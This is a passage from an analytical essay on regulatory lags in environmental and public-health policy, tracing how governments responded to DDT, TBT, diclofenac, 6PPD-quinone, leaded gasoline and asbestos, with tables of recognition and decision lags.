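| 1949: the same paper | 1972: the United States bans most uses | 23 |
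| 1949: the same paper | 2004: a global treaty restricting DDT enters into force | 55 |

The decision lag for DDT depends just as much on which action counts as the first. UN DESA dates scientific confidence to 1962 and the first national action to 1970, a lag of 8 years. But Halden notes that in 1957 American officials prohibited spraying on strips of land beside water in some areas. Most spraying continued, but if that rule counts as the first binding restriction, the lag is minus 5 years.

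The lags for acid rain vary similarly. Hocherman and colleagues report a lag of 27 years for North America, from the scientific discovery in 1963 to amendments to the American Clean Air Act in 1990, compared with 17 years for the UN.

Researchers can disagree about whether the same law was quick or slow. From the 1960s, boat owners used paints containing tributyltin (TBT), a tin compound, to keep organisms off hulls. About a decade later, scientists discovered by chance that TBT makes female sea snails grow male genitalia, which leaves them sterile. In some species this happens at one billionth of a gram per liter of water. France passed the first restrictions in 1982, mainly to protect its oyster industry, because TBT also deforms oyster shells.

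Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, call this law slow because it came more than a decade after the first reports of harm. UN DESA presents the same law as an example of quick action because France passed it soon after its oyster beds collapsed, while the evidence about the cause was far from certain. Both descriptions are accurate, since snails had been harmed for years before the oyster beds collapsed.

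The full regulatory lag for TBT was more than three decades, because a global ban took effect only between 2003 and 2008. Harbors and docks remain heavily contaminated, although mollusks are recovering in some places. Researchers spent many years and followed several false leads before they worked out how TBT affects the body, so governments would have acted even later if they had waited for a full explanation.

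### Vultures and salmon

Asia's vultures declined much faster. In the 1990s, farmers gave sick cattle diclofenac, a common anti-inflammatory drug, and left dead animals in the open, where vultures ate them. The drug causes kidney failure and death within days in *Gyps* vultures. By early 2002, vulture populations had fallen by more than 95%, and by up to 99% in some species. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci consider these probably the fastest population crashes of any birds.

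After scientists identified diclofenac as the cause of the vulture deaths, India banned its veterinary use in 2006, Nepal and Pakistan did so later that year, and Bangladesh followed in 2010. By then only a small fraction of the vultures remained. The decision lag was fairly short, but the vultures were dying so fast that most of the damage happened during the recognition lag, before the cause was known.

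By a rough calculation, earlier recognition could have left many more birds alive. If the 95% decline happened at a constant percentage rate over ten years, the population shrank by about 26% a year. Stopping the deaths after five years would have left 22% of the birds, more than four times as many as the 5% that survived ten years. The most birds also die in the first years of such a decline, because the population is largest then.

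Vultures had been eating the carcasses. Without them, feral dogs had more food and their numbers grew, which contributed to a resurgence of rabies and to human deaths. To include those deaths in the safety assessment of a cattle drug, regulators would have had to trace its effects from cattle to vultures to dogs to people.

Vultures have recovered slowly because they reproduce slowly and some farmers still use toxic drugs illegally. Diclofenac left in the environment has little to do with it, since the drug breaks down fairly quickly. Banning diclofenac alone was also too narrow. Later research showed that two related drugs, ketoprofen and nimesulide, are highly toxic to the same vultures, while another, meloxicam, is not. Switching from diclofenac to ketoprofen would have replaced one toxic drug with another.

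Researchers took decades to identify what was killing coho salmon in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, and the correction is still incomplete. People reported mass deaths of salmon in urban streams and suspected runoff from roads. Researchers eventually traced the deaths to 6PPD-quinone, which forms when 6PPD, a chemical that tire makers add to protect rubber, reacts with ozone. Rain washes particles of worn tires into streams. As of 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has banned 6PPD, though regulators are investigating it and trying to reduce the runoff.

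Standard safety tests would probably have missed both problems. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, which laboratories often use, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho salmon. Turkey vultures in North America seem to tolerate diclofenac. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci doubt that even today's most advanced tests would necessarily predict such effects. In the formal model, the overseer inspects every attribute at each revision, whereas real regulators test a few species and hope the rest respond similarly.

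### Which hazards get onto the lists

All these collections suffer from selection bias. A hazard usually gets onto a list only after people have noticed the harm and agreed on its cause, and the harms people notice are not typical. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci point out that dead vultures and dead salmon attract attention, while scientists don't have names for most species. Companies have registered about 350,000 chemicals worldwide, and researchers have conclusively linked relatively few to harm in wildlife, but Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci reject the conclusion that the others are harmless.

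Studies that leave out unnoticed harms and unfinished corrections underestimate the average lag, because the lags in those cases are still growing. Suppose ten hazards come to light in 1980, and governments end five of them after 10 years and the other five after 50. A historian who lists the completed cases in 2015 will find only the first five and report an average lag of 10 years, although the true average is 30.

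Other selection effects make the average too long. A project about late lessons has a reason to look for cases in which officials were late, and a hazard they dealt with promptly leaves less to write about. UN DESA mentions some quick responses. Four human cancers were enough to prompt action on vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastic. Seven vaginal cancers prompted action on the synthetic estrogen DES, and seven cases of male infertility prompted action on the chemical DBCP. In each case, the harm was severe and rare enough for doctors to notice it in a handful of patients.

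Nobody knows how large these opposing biases are, so the median of the UN table is not a reliable forecast for a new technology. The table does show that delays of half a century have happened repeatedly, even when someone had published a warning at the start.

### False alarms

A list of hazards that proved real also can't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. If most are wrong, a government that acts on all of them will ban many harmless products. Critics of the precautionary principle often make this argument, and a Cambridge Network piece on *Late lessons* reports their complaint that the principle is a "blunt instrument". The European Environment Agency has acknowledged that the 2001 volume left a gap here. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined past cases that people had called false positives, meaning that regulators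 had restricted something that posed little or no risk.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature on science policy and interviewed authorities on regulation and the precautionary principle. They found 88 alleged false positives, proposed a general definition of the term and looked for authentic cases among the 88. They concluded that some had been wrongly labeled false positives.

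Sorting the 88 cases tests the critics' examples, but it can't provide an error rate for precautionary regulation. Estimating that rate would require listing every precautionary restriction from a given period and finding out how many were unnecessary. The 88 cases include only those that somebody thought worth complaining about, so they probably omit products that companies quietly abandoned because they expected a ban.

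Successfully restricting a chemical also removes some of the evidence needed to judge the restriction, because researchers can't observe whether continued exposure would have made people ill. If a case counts as a false alarm only when the chemical is proven harmless, many cases will remain unresolved, and the number of confirmed false alarms will be a minimum. A looser definition could count real hazards as false alarms because the evidence against them was still weak when regulators acted.

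The project's sympathy for the precautionary principle is a further reason for care. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, attributes opposition to the principle to vested interests and to scientists who require very strong evidence before accepting a causal link. The critics' claim about false alarms could be correct even if those motives are common.

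The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If ignoring a real hazard is ten times as harmful as restricting a harmless product, acting on every warning is better than ignoring every warning as long as more than one in eleven is correct. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, more than half must be correct. The comparative studies contain many cases in which neglect did serious harm, but they don't show what share of all warnings was correct.

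## Leaded gasoline

Lead was already known to be poisonous when oil companies began adding it to gasoline. France, Belgium and Austria began restricting lead in interior paint in 1909, fourteen years before leaded gasoline was first sold (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*). Regulation was therefore delayed much less by ignorance about lead itself than by the half century it took to show that the small amounts in exhaust harmed people who never handled the fuel.

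### Warnings in the 1920s

On December 9, 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio poured a fuel containing tetraethyl lead into a test engine. The engine immediately ran more quietly and with more power, according to The Conversation. Sales began in 1923 under the name "Ethyl".

The first victims were the workers who made the additive. In 1924, men at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey suddenly developed a psychiatric illness. According to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of the sick workers had convulsions and five died. In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik counts at least 17 deaths and hundreds of poisonings among refinery workers.

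Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

A month later the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held a conference on the additive, and its makers temporarily stopped production. Everyone present agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, and the Ethyl Corporation, which held the patents, promised to make the work safe. The danger to the public was harder to deal with because exhaust had not yet caused any illness that a doctor could recognize. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive a "gift of God". *'Gift of God'* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985)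 reports that officials and scientists came under pressure to minimize the hazards to protect the growing oil and car industries.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, which examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926. It found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease even at the low levels it had seen, and it urged Congress to pay for further research. The government treated the report as permission for sales to resume but never carried out the long-term research.

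The industry had another way to stop knock. Weeks before the lead test, Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the General Motors work, had driven a high-compression car to an engineers' meeting on a blend of gasoline and alcohol. General Motors could patent the use of lead, but anyone could distill alcohol. Industry executives told the public that no alternative to lead existed, which *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) shows was false. Kovarik estimates that about 90% of American gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

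### Typical lead and natural lead

For the next four decades, most knowledge of lead's health effects came from research that the lead industry paid for. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first American health rule on leaded gasoline, report in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) that some scientists could not publish without the industry's prior approval, and that the vast majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favored the industry. The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, expected critics to prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel.

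Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth and had found that modern lead contaminated nearly every sample he handled. In a 1965 paper, he estimated how much lead people would carry if nobody had ever mined or burned it. He concluded that typical Americans carried about a hundred times that amount.

Doctors had been comparing people's lead levels with those of other people, nearly all of whom had grown up around the same contamination, so a typical level looked harmless. Patterson supplied a baseline from before the exposure began. In terms of the formal model, he showed the overseer that the omitted attribute had changed, but not yet how much the change mattered.

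This was also why regulators could make little direct use of his work. According to Bridbord and Hanson, officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought Patterson was probably right but could not convert his findings into a limit on lead in fuel. They also feared that a rule based mainly on his studies would fail if the industry discredited the studies in court.

### Two reasons to remove lead

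The first major push for unleaded gasoline came from engineers. In 1970 General Motors announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, from exhaust. Lead disables these converters, so in January 1973 the EPA required gas stations to offer fuel with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded fuel. Protecting the converters was reason enough for the rule, whether or not lead harmed people.

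The EPA also pursued a separate health rule because older cars would keep burning leaded fuel for years. Officials also wanted the rule in case carmakers found a way to meet the emission standards with lead still in the fuel. The first draft, in February 1972, tied the limit on lead in gasoline to a target for lead in the air. Critics attacked the equation relating lead in the air to lead in the blood, and the EPA accepted that the data were weak because children also took in lead from other sources. It asked scientists seven questions, including how dangerous lead in dust was for children. The revised proposal dropped the air target and relied on evidence that dirt and dust near busy roads contained a lot of lead, which children swallowed.

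Opposition also came from inside the government. The federal health department saw no firm evidence of harm to the general public, and specialists in lead paint, then the main known cause of childhood lead poisoning, worried that a campaign about gasoline would take money from their work. The 1973 Arab oil embargo made the timing worse, because refiners needed more oil to replace the octane that lead had provided. Industry witnesses warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson write that one small, old refinery eventually did, purportedly because of the rules.

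The EPA issued the health rule in late 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order requiring a decision within 30 days. The rule gave refiners five years to cut the average lead content of all their gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon. Because the average included unleaded fuel, refiners could meet part of the target by selling more of it to owners of new cars.

### How much proof a regulator needs

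Additive makers and refiners sued. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm from exhaust lead alone. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside by two votes to one. All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

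The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away at the last moment, so a law against endangering people allows officials to act before anyone suffers. The worse the potential harm, the less likely it has to be to count as danger. The EPA could draw on incomplete data and suspected relationships, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The court also gave weight to the EPA's choice of a gradual reduction over an immediate ban.

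The judges explained why the companies' test would have been impossible to pass. If exhaust adds 30 micrograms of lead to each 100 grams of a child's blood and food adds another 30, either amount alone might be harmless, but the total of 60 is dangerous. If officials had to show that each source was dangerous on its own, they could never regulate any of them, except possibly lead paint. Researchers also couldn't find an unexposed group for comparison, because lead was everywhere.

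That last problem affected the court too. Its opinion states that everyone has at least 10 micrograms, even people in places with almost no lead in the air. Patterson had argued eleven years earlier that pollution had caused such a level.

The ruling allowed a negative decision lag in practice, but the court would have struck down the rule if one judge had voted the other way.

### Evidence that arrived after the rule

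The strongest evidence about children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of baby teeth. Blood lead mostly reflects recent exposure, whereas dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, stores lead over years. The researchers collected shed teeth from young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, then compared 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low dentine lead. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on average on an intelligence test, and also did worse on tests of attention and language. None of 39 other variables, such as the parents' circumstances, accounted for the differences. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also rated the classroom behavior of 2,146 children, and they reported problems such as distractibility more often as dentine lead rose.

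Critics objected to how Needleman had selected the children and adjusted for family background. In 1983 a panel advising the EPA concluded that the published results neither supported nor refuted harm at low levels, though the agency later accepted a reanalysis. In the early 1990s two psychologists accused him of misconduct. The University of Pittsburgh cleared him of that charge but found inaccuracies in the paper's account of its methods. Bridbord and Hanson describe the attacks as an attempt by the lead industry to discredit him.

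The scientific dispute was reasonable up to a point, since poorer families often live near busy roads and no adjustment for poverty is perfect. But other research makes it unlikely that Needleman's choices produced the finding. A long-running New Zealand study that also measured lead in dentine reported in 1988 that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance. A 1990 meta-analysis strongly supported an effect on IQ at low doses, although Needleman co-wrote it.

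A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in gasoline. The two declines could have been unrelated, since lead from food and paint was also falling, but Bridbord and Hanson cite studies on six continents that found the same close relationship.

The survey could show this only because the lead in fuel had started to fall. Before the phase-down, nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per 100 milliliters of blood, so researchers could not identify harm at lower levels. The level that worried officials fell from 40 in the early 1970s to 10 by 2009. Waiting for good evidence about low doses would have delayed the regulation that helped produce that evidence.

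### The end of leaded fuel on the road

In 1985 the EPA used the new health data in a cost-benefit analysis and tightened the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline from 1986. Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from the start of 1996.

Refiners still needed octane, and many turned to MTBE, a cheap additive that also reduced smog. McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks into groundwater. He identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the crisis or made it much smaller. The Clean Air Act required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the replacement's emissions would not be as dangerous, but this test did not cover leaks from tanks.

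Japan began selling unleaded gasoline in 1972, and by 1981 less than 3% of its gasoline contained lead. Much of the world took longer, and 117 countries still used leaded fuel in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign with governments and companies to end it. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the campaign gave technical help and invested in refineries, and sub-Saharan Africa went unleaded in 2006. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded fuel. Its government had planned to sell it until the end of 2021, but stocks had run out by July, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

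### New Zealand had the evidence

New Zealand had good research of its own on leaded gasoline but used little of it. In 1974 its gasoline contained 0.84 grams of lead per liter, more than any other country's, and a government advisory council called for a reduction. In 1981 another official board recommended removing lead as soon as practicable. The Ministry of Energy replied in 1983 that the government should do nothing until a survey of blood lead had demonstrated a need.

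Wilson and Horrocks blame weak government as well as lobbying. At least eight departments and advisory bodies dealt with the question at some stage, and by 1990 reporters had trouble finding out which was in charge. The health department had no specialist in environmental epidemiology. Officials who wanted to model the options for reducing lead had to use the refining company's computer. The country's only refinery had also expanded in the early 1980s with equipment that limited how much unleaded gasoline it could make, an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

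Associated Octel, the British company that supplied the additive, lobbied officials. Octel's chief medical officer advised the health department not to put air monitors beside busy junctions, because the high readings there attracted publicity and caused "unnecessary alarm". When an Australian scientist came to present his research on lead in children, members of parliament already had Octel's critique of it. In the 1990s the company ran newspaper advertisements warning that high-octane unleaded fuel would expose people to benzene, a carcinogen. The warning had some basis, but Octel did not mention the probable carcinogens in its own product.

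New Zealand's new government decided in 1984 to introduce unleaded fuel, and the phase-out of leaded gasoline began in 1986. Two long-term studies published in 1988 linked lead to behavior problems and poor school performance in New Zealand children. Leaded gasoline remained on sale for another eight years, until September 1996. The studies seem to have had little effect on policy. The needs of modern engines counted for more at the end, because they required unleaded fuel and keeping lead therefore carried a fuel penalty. The government never estimated the health costs.

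Horrocks had done paid work on leaded gasoline for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, so this is partly a campaigner's account. But its most damaging details come from letters and official documents of the time.

### Aviation fuel

Leaded fuel is still sold for small piston-engine aircraft. AVweb's *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan* reports that this fuel is now the largest source of airborne lead emissions in the United States. The EPA formally found in 2023 that these emissions endanger public health, 47 years after the D.C. Circuit upheld a similar finding for cars.

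A 2024 US act requires airports that sold leaded aviation fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until an approved unleaded fuel suits nearly all piston aircraft, if that happens sooner. The requirement is for safety, because some engines need high-octane fuel to prevent knock, which can destroy an engine in flight. *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, aims to end the use of leaded fuel by 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. But according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, the two phases that would complete the change still have no detailed schedule, and AIN (2026) reports that the deadlines may slip.

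Three unleaded fuels are competing to replace the leaded one, and none of their developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. Each aircraft will need at least a new placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some will need engine changes. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the draft plan did not meaningfully discuss the health effects that make a quick transition necessary.

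Offering unleaded aviation fuel has not ended demand for leaded fuel. Walsh (2026), in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, reports that one airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded one. A million gallons contains about two metric tons of lead at the maximum concentration the fuel standard allows. American cars emitted about 200,000 tons a year in the early 1970s, so the remaining problem is far smaller, though it is concentrated around airports.

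### The lags and their causes

Taking Henderson's speech as the early warning, the American lags for road vehicles are:

| Lag | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1925: Henderson warns of gradual public poisoning | 1983: scientists publish the survey linking fuel to blood lead | 58 |
| Decision | 1983 | 1973: the EPA issues its health rule | −10 |
| Implementation | 1973 | 1996: the ban takes effect | 23 |
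| Regulatory lag | 1925 | 1996 | 71 |

The date of acceptance is the most debatable. In 1977, a federal health committee published a recommendation to phase out lead. Using that date instead gives a recognition lag of 52 years and a decision lag of minus 4 years, but the total lag stays at 71 years. The total is 96 years for the world as a whole and has passed 100 years for American aviation fuel.

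The United States and New Zealand both stopped selling leaded fuel for cars in 1996, even though the American phase-down began more than a decade earlier. By 1986, American leaded gasoline contained only a small fraction of its former lead. When a harm grows with the dose, the total amount burned matters more than the year sales ended, so comparing end dates misses most of what the earlier start achieved.

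American history alone can't show how much of the correction was due to concern about health. Catalytic converters and the health rule arrived together, and lead would have declined without the rule as old cars wore out. In New Zealand, health evidence had little effect until engine technology also favored removing lead. Piston aircraft, which have no converters for lead to damage, still burn leaded fuel. Both cases offer limited evidence that lead disappeared from American cars as quickly as it did partly because it was ruining expensive converters.

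Some evidence suggests that governments would cut lead even without catalytic converters to protect. The EPA's 1985 rule cut the lead in fuel for older cars, most of which had no converter, and the agency justified it largely by the health benefits. Many countries that gave up leaded gasoline after 2002 had never required converters, but by then they could buy unleaded fuel and suitable engines from countries that had already switched.

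## Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers have used it in insulation, cement, brake linings and many other products. Its dust causes asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma. These diseases usually take decades to appear, so for most of the twentieth century doctors could see only a small part of the harm asbestos had already done.

### Early warnings

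Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous to workers' health. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, nobody refuted her report, but officials ignored it.

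A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and no one looked into the nine deaths. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

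British officials looked at the question again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to do more. Insurers in the United States and Canada, who would have had to pay the claims, required less evidence, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

More deaths and medical reports in the 1920s led the British government to order a proper survey. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a specialist in dust control, studied 363 asbestos workers and compared them by length of employment. They reported in 1930 that asbestosis affected about 25% of the workers overall and 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job. It affected none of those with less than four years, so a factory that had opened three years earlier would have looked safe.

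Even these rates were probably too low, because the survey covered only people still at work and missed those who had left because they were ill. Deane had warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and that only mortality statistics can show what happened to the rest. In the 1980s, Gee heard workers at British asbestos plants cite the healthy retirees who came to the annual pensioners' party as evidence against the hazard.

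### The arithmetic of latency

Suppose disease appears 30 years after exposure and the use of asbestos doubles every 15 years. People who fall ill today breathed the dust two doublings ago, so today's cases reflect only a quarter of today's exposure. For a latency of T years and a doubling time of D years, the fraction is 2^(−T/D). With a latency of 40 years, typical of mesothelioma, the fraction is less than a sixth.

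The invented industry below starts out in year 0 using 100 tons of asbestos a year. Each ton causes one case of disease exactly 30 years later, and the government bans asbestos in year 45.

| Year | Tons used a year | New cases a year | Cases so far | Cases already caused but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 400 | 100 | 0 (the first appear) | 6,500 |
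| 45 | 800, then a ban | 200 | 2,200 | 13,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 400 | 6,500 | 8,700 |
| 75 | 0 | 800, then none | 15,100 | 0 |

When the ban begins, only one in seven of the eventual cases has appeared. Even though the ban works perfectly, the number of new cases a year quadruples over the next 30 years, so anyone judging the policy by the number of patients would think it had failed. A government that banned asbestos on the day of the first diagnosis, in year 30, would still face about 6,500 cases. Waiting until year 45 more than doubles that number.

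Unlike the overseer in the formal model, an asbestos regulator sees only the harm from dust that people inhaled 30 years earlier. Revising the rules more often would not make that information more recent.

Real exposure did not grow so steadily, and in some factories the air became less dusty. This created a different problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Whenever a study found disease, an employer could reply that the patients had worked in earlier, dustier conditions and that present conditions were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, and by then dust levels had usually fallen again, so employers could repeat it. Murray had made the same point in 1906. The claim was a guess at the time, though it may sometimes have been partly true, since less dust should mean less disease.

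### Each new disease restarted the clock

| Disease | First reports linking it to asbestos | Strong evidence | Usual latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930: Merewether and Price | Usually after 10 or more years of exposure |
| Lung cancer | 1930s | 1955: Doll | 20–25 years |
| Mesothelioma | 1940s | 1960–64: Wagner, Selikoff, Newhouse | About 40 years |

In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. He found that those with at least twenty years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. Another thirty years passed before the British government compensated workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

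Smoking was part of the reason for the delay, because as it made lung cancer common, it became harder to tell which cases were due to asbestos. German authorities had accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when the disease was much rarer. A later study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50.

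Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is so rare that a cluster stands out. In 1955 a doctor in a South African mining area noticed several cases and sent some to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They talked to the families and colleagues of 47 patients and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. For some, the only contact was playing on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Recognition was quick once doctors had noticed the cluster, but by then people had been breathing the dust for decades, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

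In 1964 Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, showed how far the harm extended beyond factories. A manufacturer had refused him access to its records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis. The figure in the British factory survey was 66%, although the two studies differed too much for a close comparison. In London, Molly Newhouse examined 76 cases of mesothelioma. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

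The economist John Kay has argued that the tragedy was not fundamentally anyone's fault and that nature played a "cruel trick". His argument is reasonable for mesothelioma, which no inspector in 1930 could have written into a rule and which the European Environment Agency also classes as a case of ignorance before 1959. But strict control of dust to prevent asbestosis, which officials knew about, would also have prevented many cancers they did not know about, because the same dust causes asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma.

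### Rules for factories

Britain acted quickly, introducing the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, a year after the survey, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only certain manufacturing processes, so they did not protect the far more scattered workers who cut, fitted, repaired and removed asbestos products, and whose exposure was often worse. Even in the factories, inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

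Meanwhile, builders and engineers kept installing asbestos. Worldwide sales peaked in 1980, half a century after the survey, according to Taenzer in *Asbestos*. One British surgeon, whom factory rules could not have protected, died of mesothelioma at 47 because damaged pipe insulation had shed dust in the tunnels under the London hospital where he trained between 1966 and 1973.

The 1931 rules also affected the evidence. Researchers concentrated on factories, where dust was partly controlled, and so saw less disease than they would have found among people who used asbestos products. Julian Peto, an epidemiologist who studies asbestos cancers, later called this focus a "stupid mistake".

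In 1969, new British regulations limited factory air to 2 million fibers per cubic meter, but the limit did not account for either cancer. Peto calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis even at that level. In 1979 a government committee recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and sprayed insulation, which builders had largely abandoned. Ministers carried out its recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months.

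The decision lag's length depends on whether the 1931 rules count as a restriction that addressed the cause. If they do, the lag was one year rather than the forty years that UN DESA's dates imply.

### The American ban of 1989

American regulators also began with particular products. EPA's *U.S. Federal Bans on Asbestos* lists a 1977 ban on asbestos in wall patching compounds and artificial fireplace embers, and a 1978 extension of limits on spraying. In 1979 the EPA started work on a general rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 it ordered a three-stage ban on making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450–800 million.

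Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule. The act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. Judge Jerry Smith (1991) wrote in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* that the agency had compared a ban only with no further regulation, when it should have calculated the costs and benefits of each milder option, starting with the mildest, and shown that none was adequate.

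The EPA's rule as a whole would have cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe would have cost $43–76 million per life. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA hoped to prevent, and the court was tempted to uphold that part of the ban. It declined because the agency had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos brakes.

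This concern about substitutes was reasonable. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over thirteen years, but it also estimated that as many as twenty cancer deaths a year were linked to factories handling PVC, the most likely substitute. The agency had refused to weigh such risks, arguing that action on asbestos should not wait for full studies of every replacement.

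Latency weakened the EPA's case in two ways. The agency had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and treated any saved later as an unquantified bonus. Smith objected that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended. A longer period might well have increased the ban's estimated benefits. But he also told the agency to discount each death from the date of injury rather than exposure, which lowers the estimated value of preventing a slow disease.

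The D.C. Circuit had been more lenient with the EPA over lead, partly because the Clean Air Act did not require the agency to rule out every milder remedy first.

The Fifth Circuit left the EPA free to try again with a better analysis, but according to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old version of the act. The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists the bans that survived, which covered flooring felt, rollboard, certain papers and any new uses of asbestos. That November, the judges clarified that the ban on discontinued products applied only to those that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule.

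### Bans in Europe

France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain's ban took effect in 1999, and the EU banned asbestos the same year, giving member states until 2005 to carry out the ban. Britain took 32 years from Deane's report to recognize the cause, one more year to pass its first rules and another 68 to end asbestos use, a regulatory lag of 101 years.

Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization. It relied largely on the idea of "controlled use", that careful handling makes asbestos safe enough. Some medical writers agreed, including another Murray (1990), who argued in *Asbestos* that the mineral was still useful to society under proper control. The WTO's appeal judges rejected Canada's case in 2001. They found no proof that controlled use would protect people such as builders and brake mechanics, and held that a country could rely on qualitative evidence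 and on respected minority opinion among scientists. The EPA had faced a much heavier burden in the Fifth Circuit, where it had to show with calculations that controls would not be enough.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that there would be 52,600 Dutch victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965 instead would have spared about 34,000 of them. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure, but the proportion is believable given how much asbestos European countries imported in the 1960s and 1970s.

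### The American rule of 2024

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still used, with phased deadlines. The main uses were brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some chlorine plants need. Olin, a chlorine producer, had warned that a ban would reduce the supply of a chemical used in water treatment.

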